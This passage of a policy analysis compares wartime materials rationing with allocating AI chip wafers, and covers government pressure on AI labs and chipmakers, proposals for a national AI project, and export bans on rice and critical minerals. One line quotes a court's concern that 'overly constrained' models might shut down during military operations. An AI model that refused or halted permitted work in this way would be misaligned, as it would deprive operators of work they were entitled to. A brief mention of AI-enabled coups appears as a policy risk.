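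They attribute this to the time it took to build new factories and to high profits, which drew companies and workers into war production. They also think the plan loosened control, since it covered fewer materials than the Production Requirements Plan and let agencies and contractors make many of the decisions.

The timing is strong evidence against Janeway, but it does not show that the plan was useless. Shipyards' steel stocks fell to their lowest level in August 1943, which might mean that the plan had discouraged hoarding, though the yards were also working as fast as they could. Output per hour in the Maritime Commission's shipyards rose by about 12 per cent between July 1943 and its first peak soon afterwards. Landon-Lane and Rockoff treat that rise as the most the plan could have contributed, and expect its actual contribution to be much smaller because the yards were also learning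 from long production runs.

The total value of munitions is also a poor measure of whether factories made the right ones. If the plan moved steel from tanks the Army did not yet need to landing craft it needed already, the total might barely change. Alan Milward, another historian, thought that without the plan the country would have lacked steel for landing craft. But some officials evaded the plan. The office that distributed aluminium parts to aircraft makers overstated its needs, kept what later writers called a "double set of books", and for about two quarters avoided the cuts the plan was supposed to force.

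Some economists think the wartime economy was less productive than its huge output suggests. Simon Kuznets, who worked for the War Production Board, estimated that war industries in the first half of 1943 were only about 75 per cent as efficient as comparable peacetime industries had been in 1939. The economic historian Alexander Field argues in *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022) that manufacturing productivity fell during the war. He blames the sudden switch to unfamiliar products, along with shortages that idled factories and encouraged hoarding. The ratings of 1942 probably made the shortages and hoarding worse. But the switch to new products would have lowered productivity under any system, so it is hard to say how much of the loss came from controls.

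### Rationing 100,000 wafers

Suppose American chip designers expect TSMC to deliver 100,000 advanced wafers next year. The armed forces want chips that would take 30,000 wafers, frontier labs 70,000 and civilian cloud companies 50,000, for a total of 150,000.

| Thousands of wafers | Requested | Only the military has ratings | Everyone has the same rating | Allotments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 30 | 30 | 0 | 25 |
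| Frontier labs | 70 | 50 | 70 | 40 |
| Civilian cloud | 50 | 20 | 30 | 35 |
| Total | 150 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If only the military has ratings, it gets its 30,000 wafers' worth of chips and the other buyers bid for the rest. In the table, the labs outbid the cloud companies and take 50,000. This system is simple to administer because the government only has to decide what the military needs.

The labs would then have a good reason to seek ratings, because they sell models to the Pentagon and could argue that their training runs serve national defence. Cloud companies could say the same about the hospitals and power grids that use their data centres. If officials accepted both arguments, there would be rated orders for 150,000 wafers and only 100,000 wafers to fill them. Under today's rules, the orders with the earliest delivery dates would be filled first. If the labs had asked for the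 earliest dates and the Pentagon for the latest, the labs would get their full order, the cloud companies would get 30,000 wafers, and the military would get none. The Pentagon could get its 30,000 wafers by raising its order to the higher DX rating, but then the cloud companies would get none, and the labs might ask for DX ratings the following year.

With allotments, the government would have to choose the quantities openly. Its reviewers might cut the military's share by 5,000 wafers, to 25,000, after finding that those 5,000 were for a data centre that would not open until the year after. They could not calculate the right way to divide the other 75,000. In the table, the cloud companies get 35,000 because so much of the economy depends on them. A government that thought a lead in AI would be decisive might give them 15,000 and the labs 60,000.

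Each lab would send its allotment number to Nvidia or another designer with its order, and the designer could buy only as many wafers as those numbers covered. The designer would also need memory. Suppose each wafer yields enough good dies for 25 finished chips, and each chip needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Chips from the 100,000 wafers would then need 20 million stacks. If memory makers could supply only 15 million, a quarter of the dies would sit unused until more memory arrived. The government would do better to allot 75,000 wafers with matching memory. If it cut each group's allotment by a quarter, the military would get 18,750 wafers, the labs 30,000 and the cloud companies 26,250.

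### How far the comparison holds

Like the wartime metals, advanced wafers and high-bandwidth memory are used in many different products. They are even easier to track because so few companies make them. Packaging would need its own limit when it was the scarcest step, but adding that limit would still be far simpler than tracking thousands of kinds of valves and motors.

The main difference is where the factories are. The War Production Board could order an American mill to ship steel and prosecute it if it cheated. Washington has no such power over factories in Taiwan or South Korea. It could limit what American designers buy, but any wafers they gave up might go to foreign buyers. Rationing the whole supply would require an agreement with the producing countries on how much each country gets.

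Chips also change much faster than metals. A pound of copper was as useful in 1944 as in 1943, but Nvidia now releases a new generation of AI chips about every year. A wafer of new chips may do far more computing than a wafer of old ones, so officials would have to keep recalculating how much computing an allotment provides. The Controlled Materials Plan took eight months from announcement to full operation, partly because the War Production Board struggled to find people who could run it. A similar delay today could last most of a chip generation. Rapid change would at least discourage hoarding.

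Officials would find it harder to check what AI companies needed. In wartime, engineers could work out how much steel went into a tank, and generals had to say how many tanks they wanted and when. A frontier lab can nearly always use more chips to train a larger model or run more experiments, so officials would have no obvious threshold for calling its request excessive. They could check whether the lab had enough power and data-centre space to use the chips, but beyond that they would have to judge how much its research was worth to the country.

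An allotment system for chips might have more time to help than the wartime plan did. Government money had helped to expand metal production quickly, and Alcoa tripled its aluminium output between 1941 and 1943, so the worst of the metal shortage was over by the time the plan was fully working. If a surge in demand deepened a chip shortage, a plan that took eight months to set up could still cover most of the years it would take to build new fabs.

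## Government control of AI labs and chip companies

A government that rations chips decides how many each company gets, but the company still decides how to use them. To influence that too, the government can favour a company with contracts, buy shares in it, dictate its terms of sale, direct its research, merge it with its rivals in a joint project, or own it outright. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke predicted that the US government would combine milder measures of this kind rather than take over the labs. Events in 2025 and 2026 have mostly fitted that prediction. However, none of the American cases began with a chip shortage, so claims about the effect of a shortage are largely inference.

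### Contracts and shares

Contracts give a government the least control. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It made similar agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI. A large lab can afford to turn down that much money, but in a shortage it would find chips much harder to refuse. A government could offer a favoured lab time on government clusters, or a priority rating for the lab's chip orders, and ask for more in return.

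In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed using this leverage for safety. Under this proposal, only labs that accepted government oversight of their largest training runs could accumulate the chips needed for them. A government could also use this leverage to make demands that serve the public less, and its leverage would grow as chips became scarcer.

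Owning shares in a company can give a government little control over it. In August 2025, the US government agreed to buy 9.9 per cent of Intel, the largest American company that makes advanced chips in its own fabs, for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share. The money came from grants that the government had promised Intel but not yet paid. The government got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. It also got the right to buy another 5 per cent, but only if Intel's stake in its manufacturing business fell below 51 per cent, which discourages Intel from selling its fabs. By contrast, Chinese state bodies have owned only 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary since 2021, and that stake lets them appoint a director.

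In a shortage, a government could pay for fabs that private investors are afraid to fund, though these would take too long to build to give quick relief. A government that owns part of Intel has a financial reason to steer American chip designers towards Intel's fabs, even when TSMC's suit them better. That conflict of interest would matter less if Taiwan's fabs stopped production, because the designers would have few alternatives to Intel.

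### The Pentagon's demand on Anthropic

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began negotiating over putting Claude on a military AI platform. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of Pentagon work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

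Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. He called the two threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential to national security.

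The Pentagon insisted that it would use the models only within the law. An official said, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception" (Albergotti, 2026, *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*). AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, later argued that a company embedded in military systems should not have a private veto over lawful operations.

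The Pentagon carried out only one of its threats. On 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then applied the label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal letter that followed was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) read it as covering only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts.

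Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts, with opposite results. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She struck down one version of the label and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other version, two to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained" models might shut down during an operation.

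On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed several rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

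Just before the deadline, Rozenshtein pointed out that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behaviour. Anthropic kept its restrictions and lost its Pentagon contracts, although other labs had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms.

A chip cut-off could change the outcome of a dispute like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic, although chips played no part in that one. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors. If chips stopped arriving, those vendors might have no spare capacity to take over a lab's work, and the Pentagon would have more reason to compel the lab than to drop it. Officials who controlled chip allocation could also give an uncooperative lab fewer chips. The lab might struggle to prove that this was a punishment, because rationing leaves nearly everyone with less than they asked for.

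### Directing research

Officials might also want to decide what a lab trains. Rozenshtein thinks the Defense Production Act gives them a weaker basis for this than for demanding an existing model on new terms, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment, if courts treat a lab's training choices as expression. He compares forced retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York rejected one of those attempts, although the FBI was relying on a much vaguer law than the Defense Production Act.

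A chip shortage would let officials avoid these legal problems. They could grant chips for a model that finds software flaws and refuse them for one that makes videos. A lab without enough chips for all its projects would probably choose the ones officials would supply.

Chinese authorities already influence, to some extent, which chips AI companies use and which companies get them. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that authorities had encouraged the lab DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's for training after technical problems. That November, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had begun to intervene in how SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, divided its output, in Huawei's favour. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand Nvidia H200 chips, mainly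 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, while other companies waited for permission.

These reports rely on unnamed sources but are consistent with each other. Beijing appears to decide which companies may buy foreign chips and to push companies towards Chinese chips. There is much less evidence that it tells each lab what to train. The DeepSeek episode suggests that officials relent when their preferred chips do not work well enough.

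### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

In 2025, the Dutch government took control over decisions at Nexperia, a chip company based in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. Before the dispute over control, about 70 per cent of its shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

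On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. For a year, Nexperia could not change its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The minister could also block or reverse company decisions (Government of the Netherlands, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). Karremans said there were serious signs that the chief executive was improperly moving technology, money and production capacity to a Chinese company of his own, which might leave Europe unable to get Nexperia's chips in an emergency. Separately, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive at the request of members of the company's management and put nearly all the shares under a trustee.

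In early October, China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Dutch government says it's relinquishing control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia*. Carmakers ran short of chips within weeks. At the end of October, Volkswagen had secured only enough parts to run its German plants for another week, Transport Topics reported. Honda stopped production at a Mexican plant and expected the shortage to reduce its North American sales by about 110,000 cars and its profit by 150 billion yen (about $1 billion), according to SemiMedia. It cut its worldwide sales forecast from 3.62 million cars to 3.34 million, though Bloomberg's *Honda Cuts Outlook on Global Chip Shortage, Gloomy EV Demand* (2025) attributes part of the cut to weak demand in Asia.

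Karremans suspended the order on 19 November, after seven weeks. By then, China had promised to allow exports of the chips as part of a trade truce with the United States. The Government of the Netherlands (2025) presented the suspension as a response to Chinese goodwill, while Taylor Wessing suspects that pressure from the car industry contributed.

The court's measures stayed in force, and the company has since split in practice. By September 2026, its Chinese arm had rebuilt its own supply chain and resumed work at the Dongguan plant. The Dutch side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss* (Wang, 2026) reports that in July, China's commerce ministry said both governments wanted the companies to settle by consultation. *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports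 that by November, Nexperia was instead seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants.

On 11 November, the Amsterdam court ruled that the officials it had appointed could look for new investors, and it ordered Wingtech not to obstruct them. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that Wingtech faces fines of up to €300 million. Wingtech says the officials proposed leaving it with the Chinese business and a minority stake in the rest, but the officials deny trying to divide the company. Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no force in China.

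The Dutch order provoked a supply stoppage rather than responding to one, because the minister could control decisions made in the Netherlands but not shipments from Dongguan. The US government would face the same limit if it took control of Nvidia, which depends on TSMC's fabs in Taiwan.

### Pressure on Nvidia's board

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 over a personal scandal with possible security implications, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. The Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had discussed using the Defense Production Act to press the board to take him back. The Pentagon said the conversations "never happened" (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*).

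The Act gives the president no power to choose a company's managers. The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* reports an official's explanation that the government could instead have made Nvidia shift production to less profitable military projects. That threat would be stronger in a shortage, because supplying the Pentagon would leave Nvidia with fewer chips for customers already waiting.

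Whether or not anyone proposed using the Act, the administration clearly tried to influence the decision. Trump said he had "convinced" the directors to bring Huang back, and Vice President Vance reportedly helped assure them that the administration did not consider Huang a security threat. Officials worried that his absence would weaken the United States in its competition with China, but no supply had stopped. Of these three companies, only Nexperia had a dispute that involved a supply stoppage.

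### Merging clusters when no new chips arrive

A joint project would bring several labs under common direction and let them train one model on their combined chips. For example, three labs might have 400,000, 300,000 and 300,000 similar chips, with each lab putting 40 per cent into its largest training run and using the rest for customers and experiments.

| | All chips | Chips in the largest run |
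|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 400,000 | 160,000 |
| Lab B | 300,000 | 120,000 |
| Lab C | 300,000 | 120,000 |
| Merged project | 1,000,000 | 400,000 |

The merged project could train on two and a half times as many chips as Lab A, the largest lab, without taking any more from customers. But if each lab's stock of chips were tripling every year, Lab A could reach that size alone in about ten months. There would then be little point in a merger, because lawyers and engineers might need most of that time to complete it.

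In a cut-off, Lab A could wait for years without getting any closer to a much larger training run. It could run its 160,000 chips for two and a half times as long, extending a four-month run to ten months, or shut down all its products and experiments to free up chips. Merging the clusters avoids both, so it is probably the quickest way to a much larger run when no new chips arrive. This is the most important argument a cut-off adds for a national project.

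The project would face practical obstacles. Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs need different software, and labs rent many of their chips from cloud companies, which would have to join too. The clusters are also far apart, which is a problem because chips in a training run normally exchange results constantly. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind had separate groups of chips train for hundreds of steps before combining their results. This cut communication about 500-fold, but the models were far smaller than those at the frontier.

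The gain is also modest compared with recent AI progress. Belfield notes that GPT-4 used about 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-2. Growth on that scale takes about ten successive increases of two and a half times, and a country can merge its labs only once.

### Arguments over a national project

Supporters of a national project often cite security as their first argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would be running some form of AI project by 2027 or 2028, partly because private labs could not stop foreign spies from stealing their models. Belfield noted, also in 2024, that no lab had reached the third of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, at which a lab can stop criminal gangs. A government could keep the most valuable models in a few well-guarded sites.

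Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson are less sure that this would help, arguing in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that a single project might also attract more serious attacks. A chip cut-off would probably make theft more tempting, since a rival that could not buy chips could still steal a model trained on them.

Hadshar and Davidson also discuss the loss of competition. Labs that fear losing customers have a strong incentive to improve their models, and separate labs can try different ideas. Competition might matter even more in a cut-off, when most progress would have to come from using the same chips more efficiently. A project could keep rival teams, as the Manhattan Project did when it developed several uranium enrichment methods at once. But those teams would share one source of chips and money, so a bad decision by the project's leaders could hold all of them back.

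Their greatest concern is concentrated power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue that anyone seizing power has so far needed many people to cooperate, and that advanced AI could do much of those people's work. If one project had the only frontier models, nobody outside it would have comparable systems to detect or resist abuse.

Aschenbrenner answers that courts, Congress and a military chain of command are better checks than the judgment of a few chief executives. The Anthropic dispute partly supports both sides. A court restrained the government, but only because a private company had refused the government's terms and could afford to sue. A team inside a national project would find it harder to refuse or sue.

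Another objection to government control is that it could alarm other countries. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang replied in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that such a project assumes rivals will accept a lasting disadvantage, when they would be more likely to retaliate. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the case for racing undermines itself, because if the winner would gain decisive power over everyone else, the other side has a strong reason to stop the race by force.

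Belfield proposes an AI project run by the United States with its allies and private companies. He thinks it would be more legitimate and less threatening than a purely national project, and he includes agreements with adversaries as a later phase. An allied project could also include countries that make chips and chipmaking machines, which would help in a shortage. China might still see little difference between an American project and an American-led one that excluded it.

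A merger of a country's AI labs would especially alarm rivals if chip supplies were cut off. It could more than double the country's largest training run without adding any chips, and a rival could not respond by buying more. The rival might merge its own labs instead.

The strength of the case for a national project depends heavily on chip supply. During a shortage like that of 2026, labs can still grow by buying chips, so merging them would bring a small gain in speed and serious political drawbacks. If the chip supply were cut off for a long time, the gain would be much larger. Concentrated power would be a danger in both cases.

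### Full ownership

Full government ownership would add little to what a joint project already offers. During the First World War, the US government took control of the country's railways without buying them. From the end of 1917 until March 1920, it pooled the competing companies' freight cars and terminals and paid the owners rent based on their earlier profits. The government could pool AI companies' computing clusters and pay their owners in much the same way.

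A 1916 law allowed President Wilson to take over the railways. Today's president would probably need a new law to seize data centres, because the Defense Production Act no longer allows requisition. In 1952, President Truman seized the steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no authority to do so.

The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Nvidia was worth about $5 trillion at the end of October 2025, compared with federal spending of about $7 trillion a year. Buying Nvidia would give the government chip designs and contracts with foreign suppliers, but no fabs that can make advanced chips. Buying a frontier lab would cost less, but much of the lab's value lies in its researchers, who could resign.

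## Why producer states ban exports in a shortage

A government that can control a chip company can also stop the company's products from leaving the country. During a shortage, an export ban is tempting because it works quickly, costs the treasury little and puts much of the burden on foreigners, who cannot vote the government out. Economists know most about bans on food exports, which governments usually impose to hold down prices at home. Governments also restrict exports of minerals, often to raise revenue, attract factories or put pressure on another government.

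### How one ban leads to the next

When a country bans or taxes exports, goods that would have gone abroad stay on its home market, so the home price falls. Less is left for foreign buyers, so the world price rises. Traders in other exporting countries can then earn more by selling abroad, which raises prices in their home markets and gives their governments a reason to restrict exports too. Importing governments cut tariffs, pay subsidies or buy early because they fear more bans, which raises the world price further.

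Martin and Anderson (2011), in *Export Restrictions and Price Insulation During Commodity Price Booms*, modelled what happens when every government tries to shield its people in this way. They found that if all countries change their trade barriers by the same proportion, the world price moves just enough to cancel the effect on domestic prices. They compare this to a crowd standing up in a stadium, where nobody sees better but anyone who stays seated sees worse.

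Suppose there are only two countries. In a normal year the exporter grows 70 tons of grain and the importer grows 30, and people in each country eat 50 tons at $100 a ton. For every $8 the price rises, people in each country eat one ton less. Then a bad harvest cuts the exporter's crop to 60 tons.

| | World price | Exporter's home price | Importer's home price | Tons traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
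| Normal harvest | $100 | $100 | $100 | 20 |
| Bad harvest, neither government acts | $140 | $140 | $140 | 15 |
| Exporter taxes exports by $40 a ton | $160 | $120 | $160 | 12.5 |
| Importer also subsidises imports by $40 a ton | $180 | $140 | $140 | 15 |

The export tax works as long as the importer does nothing, but if the importer responds with a subsidy, people in both countries pay $140, the same as if neither government had acted. The importer's government spends $600 on subsidies, and the exporter's collects $600 in tax. If either government stopped alone, its home price would rise to $160. An export quota has much the same effect, except that whoever holds the right to export collects the money.

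The process can also feed on itself, as Giordani, Rocha and Ruta, in *Food Prices and the Multiplier Effect of Trade Policy*, showed. They assume that people mind losses more than they enjoy gains, so governments step in once the price passes a level people are used to. Suppose the exporter in the example is really a group of many small countries, each determined to bring its home price back to $100. Each imposes a $40 tax, expecting that to be enough. Together, though, the taxes raise the world price by $20, so home prices fall only to $120. Each country adds another $20 of tax, which raises the world price by a further $10, and so on. The total follows from a short formula:

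final tax = price rise to be offset ÷ (1 − η)

Here η is how much the world price rises for each dollar of tax that all the exporters add. In the example η is 0.5, so the tax ends at $80, twice what each country first thought it needed. Grain then costs $100 in the exporting countries, and the importer pays $180. If the importer matched every tax with an equal subsidy, η would be 1, and no tax or subsidy could bring the price back to $100 for either side. In practice, governments run out of money or decide to tolerate higher prices.

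To test the theory, Giordani and colleagues collected monthly records of trade measures on 33 food products in 77 countries from 2008 to 2011, and counted 281 that restricted exports or eased imports. Governments were more likely to act on a product when other countries' measures already covered a larger share of its trade. Once the model included those measures, the product's price explained less of their behaviour. Each extra percentage point of trade covered was associated with staple food prices that were 1.1 to 2.8 per cent higher.

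High prices lead countries to adopt trade measures, and those measures also raise prices, so the researchers used rainfall, elections and disputes over food-safety rules to help separate the two effects. Their upper estimate, a 2.8 per cent price rise for each percentage point of trade covered by measures, still looks too high. Measures covered about 36 per cent of the rice trade, so at that rate they would have roughly doubled the price, leaving almost none of the rise to other causes. The researchers' data also left out subsidies and usually the size of each measure, so a small quota change counted the same as a total ban.

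### The rice panic of 2008

The price of rice tripled in under four months in early 2008, although the world had just grown a record crop and stocks were not especially low. Slayton (2009), in *Rice Crisis Forensics*, mainly blames the governments of India, Vietnam and the Philippines. India and Vietnam had supplied 34 per cent of the world's rice exports in 2007.

India acted first. It needed to replace wheat after a poor crop, but imported wheat cost more than its own rice earned abroad, and elections were approaching. In October 2007 it banned exports of all rice except basmati, then allowed them only above a high minimum price, and restored the full ban in April 2008. Vietnam stopped new sales for most of the same period. The Philippines, the largest importer, tried to secure its supply with huge purchases that it announced in advance, which told sellers to hold out for more. The prices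 it paid for Vietnamese rice show how fast the panic grew:

| Purchase | Price per ton, including freight |
|---|---|
| December 2007 | $410 |
| January 2008 | $481 |
| March 2008 | $716 |
| April 2008 | $1,200 |
| June 2008 | about $940 |

In the 2008 rice crisis, fear seems to have mattered more than lost supply. India's exports of ordinary rice fell by about 3.25 million tons that year, but Thailand exported about 3 million tons more than usual in the year to September. Traders also evaded India's minimum price, probably with false invoices. Still, buyers could not be sure that Thailand would keep selling, especially after its commerce minister told farmers to wait for higher prices and its government proposed a rice exporters' cartel. Malaysia and Nigeria announced plans to buy extra rice, much as chip buyers placed double orders after the pandemic.

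The export bans did not keep rice prices stable at home. Prices in Ho Chi Minh City doubled within two days in late April as local traders rushed to buy. In India, retail prices were 9.6 per cent higher than a year earlier when the restrictions began and more than 27 per cent higher by July 2008. Slayton attributes most of that rise to the higher prices the Indian government was paying its own farmers. Indian prices might have risen further without the ban.

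Martin and Anderson estimated how much trade policy added to world rice and wheat prices between 2005 and 2008. For each country they calculated the ratio of the price farmers received to the price at the border. If that ratio falls, the government is probably shielding its people from higher world prices. The world average fell by 46 per cent for rice and 28 per cent for wheat. From this they calculated that attempts to shield home markets caused about 45 per cent of the rise in the world rice price and almost 30 per cent of the rise in the wheat price.

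These estimates are rough because they treat output as fixed and rely on the assumption that buyers in different countries respond to prices in similar ways. They could also include slow adjustment of home prices as an effect of government policy, and the data for developing countries were weak after 2004. Some countries did protect themselves. Asian governments held down wheat prices more than other governments did, so they probably passed some of the instability on to other regions.

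News of extra supply helped to end the panic before any of the rice arrived. Japan was holding 1.5 million tons of imported rice that trade rules had obliged it to buy and that its people did not want. KUNC's *How fear drove world rice markets insane* (2011) explains that Japan needed US consent to re-export the American part. In May 2008, Slayton and the economist Peter Timmer campaigned for that consent, and the United States gave it within days. World prices fell by 25 per cent in two weeks, according to *Popping the Rice Price Bubble*, an account by CGD, the think tank that ran the campaign. The Philippines had also just stopped buying, so the announcement does not account for the whole fall. Japan later promised to release 300,000 tons but shipped less than 117,000 tons as food aid that year.

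India restricted rice exports again in September 2022, taxing some kinds and banning broken rice. In July 2023, facing a possible drought and an election the next spring, it banned exports of ordinary white rice. Its total rice exports fell by a third, from 21.3 million tons in the year to August 2023 to 14.3 million the following year. *India lifts export restrictions on rice*, from the International Food Policy Research Institute, finds that the world price averaged about 20 per cent higher while most of the limits were in force. The rise was much smaller than in 2008, probably in part because Thailand and Vietnam kept exporting.

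IFPRI estimates the extra cost to consumers in sub-Saharan Africa at $3.8 billion. That is probably too high, because IFPRI multiplied all the rice they ate, including locally grown rice, by the full rise in the world price. Indian shoppers saw little measurable benefit. Retail prices kept rising through much of 2023 and were still about 10 per cent above their earlier level when India lifted most of its limits on rice exports in September and October 2024.

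Bans are also easier to impose than to lift. In early 2009, India's government held far more grain than its own rules required, and inflation had fallen to 3 per cent, but it still refused to allow exports of ordinary rice before an election.

### Minerals and leverage

The OECD (2026), a group of mostly rich countries, keeps an inventory of export restrictions on critical raw materials. The number grew fivefold between 2009 and 2024, although it rose by only 0.6 per cent in 2024. India, China, Argentina, Vietnam and Burundi introduced more than half of the new ones. In 2022–24, restrictions applied to about 16 per cent of world trade in these materials, up from 12.4 per cent in 2009–11. The share was about 70 per cent for cobalt and manganese and 45 per cent for rare earths, 17 metals used in magnets, lasers and electronics.

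Most of these export restrictions are taxes or licences, but bans made up about a quarter of the new ones in 2024. In 47 per cent of the cases where governments gave a reason that year, the reason was revenue. Other governments wanted to protect local supply or get companies to process the ore at home. A government that restricts exports to put pressure on a rival has good reason to record a different motive, so these figures are poor evidence of how common that is.

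China is the most conspicuous example of a state using mineral exports as leverage. In 2010 it produced nearly all the world's rare earths and cut its export quota by about 40 per cent. That September, after Japan detained a Chinese fishing captain near disputed islands, Japanese importers reported that shipments had stopped. China denied imposing an embargo, and researchers Amy King and Shiro Armstrong later found no clear sign of one in Japanese trade data. The OECD still calls the episode economic coercion. Some rare earth prices rose more than tenfold by the summer of 2011, then collapsed as manufacturers reduced their use of rare earths and mines opened elsewhere. Molycorp, which had reopened an American mine, went bankrupt in 2015.

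China's later controls came soon after American and allied limits on chip technology. In July 2023, days after the Netherlands published new limits on exports of chipmaking machines, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences. Both metals go into specialised chips and optical equipment, and China makes more than 90 per cent of the world's germanium and an even larger share of its gallium. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip rules, China banned exports of both metals and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, it answered new American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths. Ford had to close a Chicago plant for a week in May because it lacked rare-earth magnets.

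China issued its widest export rules in October 2025, soon after the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies' subsidiaries. The rules added five more rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), and for the first time covered goods made abroad with Chinese material. The United States had long claimed similar authority over foreign-made chips. China also said it would review case by case any exports for making advanced logic or memory chips, which could have affected TSMC, Samsung and their equipment suppliers.

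President Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff. Within three weeks the two governments had agreed a truce in which China suspended the October rules for a year and the United States suspended its subsidiary rule. On 9 November 2026, a day before the Chinese suspension was due to end, Beijing extended it by two months while it negotiated a broader trade deal, as Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) reports. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) describes a similar extension for the American metals ban. In early December 2026, the main controls stood as follows:

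| Chinese control | Introduced | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | 2023 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on exports of dual-use goods to American military users | December 2024 | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Licences for five more rare earths, and rules for goods made abroad | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

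Bans meant as leverage differ from food bans in whom they target and when they can end. India's rice bans applied to nearly all buyers and became hard to defend once harvests were good. China's metals ban targeted one country, and Beijing could suspend it without any change in supply, then restore it if talks failed. China's helium ban of July 2026 looks more like a food ban, since China imports much of its helium and probably feared running out.

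Using this leverage also tends to weaken it, because buyers look for other suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which now runs Molycorp's old mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price so that cheap Chinese exports could not ruin it as well. But new mines and refineries take years to build, and until they open, the threat of an export ban remains strong.

### What WTO law allows

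Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the World Trade Organization (WTO) main treaty on trade in goods, forbids most export bans and quotas, but it allows temporary limits that prevent or relieve "critical shortages of foodstuffs or other products essential" to the exporting country. The GATT generally leaves governments free to tax exports, although some, including China, gave up much of that freedom when they joined the WTO.

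WTO judges have read the exception for critical shortages narrowly. In a case about Chinese raw materials that ended in 2012, they held that a temporary limit must meet a passing need and that a critical shortage must be grave. China's quota on one kind of bauxite failed because it had lasted at least a decade with no end in sight. A country that banned AI chip exports for a year after losing Taiwan's output would have a good case. A ban that lasted through several years of ordinary shortage, while factories produced more chips each year, would be harder to defend.

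A government could instead invoke Article XXI, which lets it take any action it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations. In 2019, a WTO panel ruled in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine that judges may check whether such an emergency exists, but it accepted Russia's claim that one did. The United States maintains that each country alone can decide, and it gave that reason in 2022 when it rejected rulings against its steel tariffs. The article also covers goods that supply a military establishment, a provision that a government could cite if it regards AI chips as military equipment.

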